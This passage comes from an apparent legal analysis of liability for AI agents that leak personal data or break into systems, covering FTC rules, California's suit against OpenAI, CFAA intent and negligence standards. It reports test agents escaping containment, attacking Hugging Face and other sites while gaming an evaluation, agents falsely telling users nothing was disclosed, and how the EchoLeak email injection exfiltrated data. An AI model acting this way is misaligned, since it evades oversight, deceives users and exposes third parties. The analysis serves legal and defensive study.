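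Both companies had deliberately installed the code that sent the data. When an agent forwards a patient's file to a stranger, nobody has chosen that disclosure, but the rule doesn't require intent. The patient's permission to send emails doesn't cover the disclosure, because the patient wanted the file to go to a specialist, though the provider might argue otherwise. An agent that only accesses more data than it should probably wouldn't trigger the rule, since no outsider acquires anything.

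It is less clear whether the rule covers every agent. A product such as ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect medical records and wellness apps, resembles a personal health record. A general-purpose email agent that finds a blood test in an attachment is harder to classify. The agent can draw on many sources, and a health provider created the test result. Both facts suggest that the rule applies. But the agent's provider could argue that it offers a tool for handling email, not a health record. That argument is weaker once the agent saves the result to long-term memory and uses it to answer health questions.

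Even where the rule applies, it penalizes a provider for failing to give the required notices, not for the leak itself. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation as of 2025. A provider whose agent leaks files every week complies with the rule if it reports each leak properly, though the FTC could then use the reports to build an unfairness case under section 5.

The FTC is still active in this area. On July 29, 2026, it and several states announced a case against the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging deceptive and unlawful privacy practices.

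### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC is also investigating the companies behind the most widely used agents. An agency spokesperson told CBS News that the inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and others in the industry, and is about possible dangers to consumers. The agency later confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

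The contents of the subpoenas are less certain. The main account, Curi's Axios story *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), relies on one unnamed person for these details. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), that person said each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and documents about privacy policies. The same person said the FTC would send demands to outside AI organisations and make executives testify. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that the agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

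If the account of the documents is right, the FTC is collecting the information it would need for a deception case, including what the companies told consumers and what their systems did. But it has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law in this investigation, and nothing it has confirmed shows that it is looking specifically at leaks from personal agents.

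## When an agent breaks into someone else's system

Suppose the clinic's scheduling agent uses a password from an old email to log in to a partner hospital's calendar. While looking for free slots, it opens the records of 3,000 hospital patients, most of whom have never dealt with the clinic. The clinic is not the hospital's business associate or processor, because it did not take the data on the hospital's behalf.

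The patients have a relationship with the hospital, which must protect their records. The hospital is therefore easier to hold liable than the clinic whose agent broke in. To hold the clinic liable, the patients or a regulator need a law that does not require an existing relationship, such as computer-crime law, public nuisance or negligence.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its platform. Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap* that the company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose models were behind it. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing them in an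 environment meant to contain them.

The attack lasted about two and a half days. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

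The independent evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, not to steal the answers. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* says instead that the agents calculated that hacking was the fastest way to a high score. On both accounts, nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they weren't looking for personal data.

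### California's complaint

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law. Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

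Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that talk of rogue AI obscures this. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable and could carry out cyberattacks, yet deliberately left out or removed safeguards when testing them. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

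Some outside evidence suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. In May 2026, researchers from several universities and AI companies, including OpenAI, published a paper on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that OpenAI's agents were attempting. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes that one model succeeded 210 times in the paper's tests, but only 120 successes counted because the model had used a different weakness from the assigned one in the other 90. This gave OpenAI reason to expect agents to stray from their assigned target. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have expected them to leave the test environment and attack another company.

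Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled its users and the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them, but it didn't follow its own policies. For example, it allegedly lacked the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy.

The complaint describes the Hugging Face incident as one of many. California Attorney General Bonta reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These losses of control can occur inside OpenAI, so the figure is not a count of hacked organisations. In one case, agents obtained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems.

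*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other alleged targets, including the Wikimedia Foundation, the software repository RubyGems and Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. According to the state, some of those agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Like the hospital's patients, those employees had their data exposed to a company they had no dealings with.

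#### What the state wants

California is asking the court to restrain OpenAI, order an end to the nuisance (*abatement*) and make OpenAI give up money it gained through the violations (*disgorgement*). It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control against two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, the total could be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on more than 240,000 violations. The allegation about OpenAI's assurances may therefore lead to far larger penalties than the break-ins.

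The people whose records the agents reached would not usually receive any of the penalties. They could sue OpenAI for negligence, but they would have to persuade a court that the company owed them a duty and that they had suffered a kind of harm the law compensates. If an agent saw only an employee's address, the employee would struggle to show such harm.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had "undertaken an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

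The second point has some factual support. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). If every leading developer has the same difficulty, OpenAI can argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. Courts treat normal practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can find that a whole industry has been careless.

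The argument about unequal treatment helped the hospital in *M.D. Anderson*, but that court was reviewing a penalty a federal agency had imposed, while Bonta is asking a judge to decide the case from the beginning. The argument is also no defense to the allegation about misleading assurances, which depends on what OpenAI itself told people.

The two sides disagree about how transparent OpenAI has been. Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that his state was joining a 15-state coalition seeking answers about the breach. The FTC is investigating separately.

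No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations, and no further filings in the case had been reported by early December 2026. The lack of reported filings is weak evidence about OpenAI's defence, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

### Why the state may have avoided computer-crime law

The complaint's title page cites no computer-crime statute, although the incident looks like a clear case of hacking. The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its most relevant offence requires that a person *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation, or beyond what they are authorised to do, and obtain information from it. California's counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), generally requires the person to act *knowingly* and without permission.

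The difficulty of proving what OpenAI intended or knew is a more likely reason that California didn't prosecute than the limits of the CFAA. Only the federal government can bring criminal cases under the CFAA, but California could have used its own statute.

Lack of authorisation is easy to show, since Hugging Face did not invite the agents in. Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a human who knowingly did the same thing would have committed a crime, but that the question is more complex when an autonomous agent does it. Intent has to belong to a person or company, and there are several ways to look for it.

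A prosecutor could prove intent most directly by finding someone at OpenAI who wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, but nobody has produced evidence of such a person. A prosecutor could argue instead that OpenAI meant its agents to hack, because hacking was the point of the test, and that it doesn't matter which computer they hacked.

*United States v. Morris* (1991) shows the limits of this argument. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through the early internet and crashed many computers. He had not meant to crash them, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the CFAA required him to intend the unauthorised access, not the damage. OpenAI also started a program that did more than the company wanted. But Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to attack only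 the targets inside the test. Telling an agent to break into a practice target does not in itself mean that a company intends to break into a real one.

The law also sometimes treats people as intending a result if they know it is practically certain to follow. OpenAI might meet that standard if agents had escaped from nearly every test and it had known this and carried on. The 80 incidents don't establish that, because the figure comes without the total number of tests, and at least some of the incidents were discovered only after the Hugging Face attack. Running a test despite a known risk of escape is closer to recklessness. The CFAA penalises reckless damage, but only if it results from intentional access.

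A court could also attribute the agents' own aims to OpenAI, much as it can attribute an employee's intent to an employer. This would fit Diamantis's proposal to treat some algorithms as employees. But if an agent is merely a company's instrument, as the Restatement's comment on computer programs implies, it has no intent that a court could attribute to the company. Even under AB 316, the prosecutor or claimant still has to prove intent.

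Cohen and colleagues treat the CFAA question as open, and the same problem arises in Britain. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The law firm asks whether it should be an offence for a company to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm.

The clinic's liability would depend on its instructions and on what it knew. If a receptionist told the agent to get into the hospital's calendar by any means, intent would be fairly easy to prove. If the agent did so without being told to, the clinic would have a good defence for the first login. That defence would weaken once a manager saw the logins in the activity log and let them continue. A company that never checks its agents may therefore be safer under computer-crime law than one that finds a break-in and is slow to stop it.

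Bonta's theories avoid this problem because they don't require a deliberate break-in. Poor monitoring makes it harder to prove that OpenAI intended the access, but it supports the claim that OpenAI's testing was unsafe and its assurances were false.

OpenAI could also contest a public nuisance claim by arguing that each hacked organisation suffered a private injury, not an injury to the public. Bonta answers that the agents threatened anyone with an internet-connected computer and attacked code databases on which countless applications depend.

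OpenAI could also argue that its case differs from *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the best-known modern nuisance case in California. In that case, an appeals court held three companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies wanted people to use the paint, but OpenAI did not want its agents to leave the test. The state would reply that OpenAI chose to run the tests, knew the danger and kept the benefits.

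#### A private suit under the hacking law

A private suit may test the computer-crime theory sooner. On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in the same court. The suit alleges that OpenAI violated the CDAFA by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing someone or something to access them (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It also invokes AB 316. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

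The phrase "causes to be accessed" in the California statute helps LASST, because a company can cause an agent to enter a computer without entering it itself. But LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Its right to sue is also in question, because the CDAFA gives a civil claim to owners and lessees of the affected computers or data who suffer damage or loss, and LASST doesn't run Hugging Face.

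### An agent that a user authorised

In *Amazon v Perplexity*, by contrast, users told an agent which site to visit and gave it access to their accounts. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and buy them. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and the CDAFA.

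On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company could violate the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even if users had given it permission. On this view, an agent with a customer's password would still need Amazon's permission to use the customer's account.

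The Ninth Circuit vacated Chesney's order on August 4. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim because the customer, using Perplexity's tool, was the one who did the "access" to Amazon's computers, not Perplexity. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's observation that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on directions from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the lower court.

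The ruling is narrow and came early in the case, before a trial. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires for its claim. The court also left open whether a developer could ever control an agent enough to count as the one accessing a computer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* interprets the ruling as covering California's statute as well as the CFAA, while ZwillGen describes only a CFAA holding. The institute had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's interpretation.

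OpenAI could use the decision to argue that if Perplexity did not access Amazon, even though its servers sent the assistant instructions for moving around the site, then OpenAI did not access Hugging Face through agents that had escaped its control.

The better reading is probably less helpful to OpenAI. The Ninth Circuit could treat Perplexity as a toolmaker because it could treat a customer as the person using the tool. OpenAI built the agents in the Hugging Face incident, set their task and ran them on its own behalf, so if anyone accessed Hugging Face, it was OpenAI. A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI did so intentionally.

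The clinic's case is somewhere in between. The clinic uses a vendor's tool, so under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the clinic rather than the vendor may have accessed the hospital's calendar. But Amazon's customers had chosen the site and had accounts there, while the clinic chose only the task and the agent found the password itself.

### Does the operator become a controller?

If the clinic and the hospital are in Valencia, the GDPR applies to both. The hospital remains the controller of its own records and has to prove that its security was appropriate, even though the clinic's agent broke in. It is harder to say whether the clinic also becomes a controller of the data its agent reached.

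The clinic's best argument is that it chose only to schedule its own patients and never decided to process the data the agent found about the hospital's patients.

The argument that the clinic is the controller of the copy seems stronger. The agent was the clinic's means of doing its work, and it opened the records for the clinic's purpose of filling its appointment book. Unlike Skelton in *Morrison*, an agent can't become the controller of a copy, so the most natural candidate is the clinic, which ran the agent. Otherwise nobody would owe a controller's duties for the copy on the clinic's servers, except perhaps the hospital, which can't delete it.

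The clinic's legal position is much clearer once it discovers the data. If it keeps the records to investigate what happened, it is a controller for that storage because it has chosen the purpose. It would need a legal basis for keeping them and, unless an exception applied, would have to tell the hospital's patients where it got their data. It should keep only what the investigation requires.

The authority could fine the clinic only if it showed at least negligence. Leaving an old password in a mailbox that an agent could search, and not limiting where the agent could log in, might count as negligence. The hospital's patients could also claim compensation from the clinic if they suffered damage, even if they had no contract with it.

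OpenAI's test agents also raise the question of whether the GDPR applies to tests run outside the EU. Stanciuc reports that the agents' alleged targets included DseWiki, a German site. The GDPR doesn't cover everything a company outside the EU does just because it has EU customers. OpenAI serves Europeans, but an internal test in the United States isn't obviously connected with that service. A European whose data such an agent reached might therefore have a GDPR claim against the hacked site but not against OpenAI.

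### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began changing its testing before California sued. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described that pause and its later safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

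| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| September 20 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September 25 | OpenAI announces the September pause, according to the complaint |
| September 29 | LASST sues |
| September 30 | Bonta serves a subpoena, according to the complaint |
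| October 1 | The September pause ends |
| November | OpenAI describes its new containment measures |
| November 16 | California sues |

Both pauses began before the subpoena, so it can't have caused them, although OpenAI may well have expected an investigation. The September pause also suggests that the summer's changes were not enough, because a model got online again two months after the Hugging Face attack.

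OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in its containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

Cutting off an agent's internet access addresses the Hugging Face failure most directly, because an agent that can't reach another company's computers can't break into them. The 35-second stop helps only if someone or something notices the problem. It would have made little difference in July, when OpenAI did not know about a two-and-a-half-day attack until the victim told it. According to CyberScoop, evaluators including METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written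 instructions to restrain those models.

California's evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using later precautions to prove that a defendant was at fault earlier, so OpenAI's improvements shouldn't count as an admission. The improvements could also help the company resist a court order, which is harder to justify if the danger has passed. Bonta can cite the September incident in reply and argue that OpenAI could later remove a voluntary safeguard.

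## What counts as reasonable protection against agent failures

California's case against OpenAI will depend partly on whether the company's precautions were good enough. Most laws that apply to leaks use the same test, in words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". A clinic with poor precautions can therefore break the law even if no data leaks, and a leak doesn't by itself mean that the clinic broke the law.

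This standard differs from strict liability, which makes a company liable for harm however careful it was, and from a guarantee of security, which any leak would breach. Lawmakers almost never require such a guarantee, though a vendor can give one in a contract or an advertisement.

If a clinic's scheduling agent emails a patient's file to a stranger, strict liability requires little more than proof that the email was sent and caused harm. Liability for unreasonable protection also requires that the clinic failed to take a precaution it should have taken. In a US negligence case, the patient normally has to prove that the clinic's precautions were inadequate, while under the GDPR the clinic has to prove that they were appropriate.

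### The Hand test

The best-known way to decide whether someone owed a precaution comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) with the probability that the barge would otherwise break away (P), multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P × L should count only the harm the precaution prevents.

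Suppose a clinic's agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a serious leak, which would do $10 million of harm to patients. Suppose also that the clinic could cut that chance to 1% by paying $100,000 a year for a system that holds any email from the agent to an unfamiliar address until a person approves it. The expected harm would fall from $500,000 a year to $100,000. Since the system would prevent $400,000 of expected harm for $100,000, the clinic is negligent if it goes without it.

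A second system, also costing $100,000, would cut the remaining chance of a leak from 1% to 0.5%. That prevents only $50,000 of expected harm, so the clinic isn't negligent if it doesn't buy it. If the clinic buys the first system and a file leaks anyway, it isn't negligent, although it would still have to pay for the harm under strict liability.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but a court may not need precision. The first system is worth its cost whenever a leak would do more than $2.5 million of harm, so the two sides could disagree widely about the harm and still agree on whether the system was worth buying. Putting a dollar value on distress or embarrassment is the bigger difficulty. Courts rarely do the arithmetic openly, and American judges usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done.

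Cost is only one of the factors the GDPR lists for deciding what protection is required, so a regulator could require a measure that costs more than it saves. The AEPD says controllers must weigh all the factors when they choose and configure an agent, and while it runs.

The burden of a precaution also includes the work the agent can no longer do. *AgentLeak* tested a filter that removed unneeded personal data from messages between agents and from their shared memory. In 120 test scenarios, the filter cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. At a clinic, that would mean a receptionist handling about five more requests in every hundred, which seems a small burden for protecting medical records.

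### What tests make foreseeable

A deployer can only guard against risks it knows or should know about. Published tests matter in court because they show how agents tend to fail before any particular agent has failed.

*AgentLeak* gave pairs of agents 1,000 tasks in health care, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 pieces of sensitive information, but the agents needed only three. Across five models and 4,979 runs, unneeded information appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs and in internal messages in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, data leaked inside the system but not in the final answer.

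Internal messages leaked data about as often without an attacker (69.3% of runs) as with the strongest kind (66.3%), so a deployer can't assume that only outsiders cause leaks. The models date from 2024, though. Also, a message between two of a clinic's own agents may break a data minimisation rule without exposing anything to a stranger.

Agents can also break the law while carrying out harmless requests. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 60 ordinary workplace requests, expanded to 600 by rewording. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, and the requests covered six areas of EU law, including data protection. The researchers checked each agent's first tool calls against a list of illegal choices. The models acted lawfully in only 38.1% to 55.3% of runs. Adding the text of the relevant law to the instructions of the best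 performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, barely changed its score.

The results are rough because the researchers dropped runs in which the model never called the necessary tool. In the worst category, this left only about 30% of the runs.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested much newer models on 936 office tasks, using working copies of email, calendars, chat and other applications. In one, a human resources employee asked an agent to send a manager an update about a job candidate. The agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, added details from a confidential background check. The researchers tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, including these six:

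| Model | Agent software | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

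All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, so an agent that does its job well may still leak data. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher under one company's software than under another's, which suggests that a vendor can't put all the blame on the model developer. The agents protected obvious secrets better, leaking an average of 17.1% of credit card details but 76.5% of travel booking details.

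Many deployers rely on a written instruction to keep data private. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested one such instruction, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details." Each agent learned a private fact on one website and then did a task on another, where it could choose a general option or one that revealed the fact. For instance, it could register the user for an event as an individual or as a member of a trade union. Agents revealed the fact in 61.1% of sessions, and in about a third of those they assured the user that they had disclosed nothing. Given these results, a deployer would struggle to defend an instruction as its only safeguard.

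### What a laboratory rate can prove

Guo and colleagues worded their tasks to encourage oversharing and kept only those on which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. These percentages therefore measure how agents behave in difficult situations, not how often a particular clinic's agent leaks, and ordinary work would produce far fewer leaks.

Even a much lower leak rate would matter to a busy deployer. An agent that handled 40,000 requests a year and leaked at one hundredth of the lowest rate in the table would still leak 130 times a year. The test is therefore good evidence that a leak was foreseeable, but poor evidence of the probability in Hand's formula. To estimate that probability, a court would want the deployer's own tests and logs from an agent with the same permissions doing the same kind of work.

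A test can also show that a precaution was available and effective. Attackers hijacked a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts with its safeguards off and 0.5% with them on, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. A deployer that turned such safeguards off to save time would have a weak case that its protection was reasonable.

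A good test score in one setting does not show that an agent is safe in another. An earlier VentureBeat report on Claude Opus 4.6 says that none of 200 attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The coding result is therefore the wrong evidence for a vendor to cite when selling an agent that reads email.

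Comparisons between models can also mislead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the automated attacker in its injection test had trained against Claude models, which could make other models look safer than they are. Another weakness of fixed tests is that developers can train models to pass them. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used attackers that adapted to each answer and drew privacy leaks from health chatbots in 86% of scenarios.

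### Prompt injection and the attacker's share

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, shows how an injection can work without any mistake by the victim. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email as background and follow the instructions in it. Those instructions made Copilot put confidential information into a web address that the employee's browser loaded automatically, sending the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

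In negligence law, a deployer that had a duty to guard against a kind of crime usually can't defend itself by blaming the attacker who committed it. A hotel that leaves its guests' doors unlocked, for example, can't answer a claim by blaming the burglar. The attacker's share of the blame doesn't show that the clinic was careful, though it may reduce what a Californian patient collects.

The better defence is that prompt injection has no complete fix, so nobody can be negligent for failing to apply one. It is true that no complete fix exists. *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and broke every model, in a competition that UK and US government institutes helped to design.

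Newer models resist prompt injection much better. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content, compared with about 0.05% of those that a user typed directly, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's successor resisted 99.79% of hidden attacks, a failure rate of 0.21%. But an attacker can easily try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who sent 1,000 malicious emails would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

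Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees that training has made these attacks much harder. But even after a test in which 6,000 attempts failed, he advised against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Leaking a medical file by email would be damage of this kind.

The second half of the defence doesn't follow, because the clinic can reduce what a successful attack would obtain even if it can't perfect the model. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack stays at 5%, but the clinic limits the agent to names and appointment times, so a leak does $200,000 of harm instead of $10 million. The expected yearly harm falls from $500,000 to $10,000 without any improvement in the model. The lack of a complete fix therefore strengthens the case for limiting access, since the clinic knows that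 some attacks will work.

Showing that everyone else gives agents the same wide access would not help the clinic much either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

The defence is much stronger for a customer than for a vendor when the flaw is like EchoLeak. Copilot's customers couldn't inspect or repair it, so a company that had sensibly limited each employee's access to files could have done little more. Microsoft had a filter against malicious instructions, but the researchers bypassed it. Whether the filter was reasonable protection is arguable, but a vendor that builds the same weakness into an agent now can't claim it was unknown.

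### Is "reasonable" too vague to enforce?

Companies have long objected that they can't obey a standard that doesn't specify what they must do. In American law this is the *fair notice* objection, that the government may not punish someone under a rule whose meaning they had no fair chance to know.

The leading case on what counts as reasonable protection is *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Hackers broke into the hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points.

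Wyndham argued that the FTC had never issued rules specifying what security a hotel needed. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. It held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant, and that under the statute's unfairness test, companies should weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security. That comparison is close to Hand's. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline, but didn't think Wyndham's was one of them, because the company had been hacked three times.

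*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) limited what the FTC can order a company to do after a security failure. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with data on 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order because it didn't require or prohibit any specific act, so a judge could not have decided whether LabMD had obeyed it.

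The court in *LabMD* assumed for the sake of argument that careless security could be an unfair practice, so its decision didn't overturn *Wyndham*. Under the two cases, the FTC can accuse an agent's provider of unreasonable security, but if it wins, its order must be precise. An order not to let the agent send files to an address the user has not approved would probably be precise enough, unlike an order to make the agent reasonably secure. But FTC orders often last 20 years, and a precise order about today's agents could be obsolete within two years.

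A deployer has a weak claim that it lacked fair notice if its agent could read every file and email anyone, because researchers have published a lot about the risks of that design. The claim is stronger when the alleged failure is subtle, such as not testing whether an agent's choices on one website reveal what it read on another.

### Measures that regulators now name

Regulators have begun to say what they expect for agents, which makes the standard less open-ended. Some of these measures restate binding rules, and others are only advice:

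| Measure | Who names it | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: no more access than the job needs | AEPD and FINRA for agents; HIPAA and the FTC Safeguards Rule in general terms | Binding under HIPAA and the Safeguards Rule, within their limits; otherwise guidance |
| Logs of what the agent read and sent | AEPD and FINRA for agents; HIPAA and the Safeguards Rule for systems and users | Binding in general terms; the detail for agents is guidance |
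| The Rule of 2 | AEPD | Guidance |
| Automatic cut-offs when an agent opens or sends unusual amounts of data | AEPD | Guidance |

The AEPD advises logging the information an agent processes at each step, the sources it consults and what it exchanges with outside services, not just who opened which file. Its advice on access includes credentials that expire and a person's approval before an agent gains wider permissions. A clinic could put most of this in place with ordinary security tools.

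The Rule of 2 is harder to apply than it sounds. It would bar a scheduling agent that reads incoming emails and acts on them automatically from using personal data, but the agent needs patients' names. Having a person approve its actions would satisfy the rule but reduce the time the agent saves. The clinic could also replace free text with a form where patients pick a date, which would leave little room for hidden instructions. The form looks like the better choice for simple appointments, though the clinic may then not need an agent.

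Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the AEPD's guidance the current benchmark and a likely preview of what other European regulators will expect. That is probably right in practice. Guidance can't create a duty, but a court deciding what was appropriate will look for a published standard, and there are few others.

The United States has no equivalent yet. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes many of the country's technical standards, asked the public for information about securing AI agents. That request is not binding, and even NIST's finished security guidance is generally voluntary for private companies. But courts and regulators often use that guidance as evidence of good practice, so a NIST standard for agents could matter a good deal in a negligence case.

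A deployer may have good reasons to reject a measure that a regulator recommends. HIPAA already allows this for some of its security measures, which it calls *addressable*. An organisation that decides one of these isn't reasonable for it must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. A clinic that decides against following the Rule of 2 could do the same, and its written reasons would be far more useful if they were recorded before any leak.

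## What counts as a breach, and who must report it

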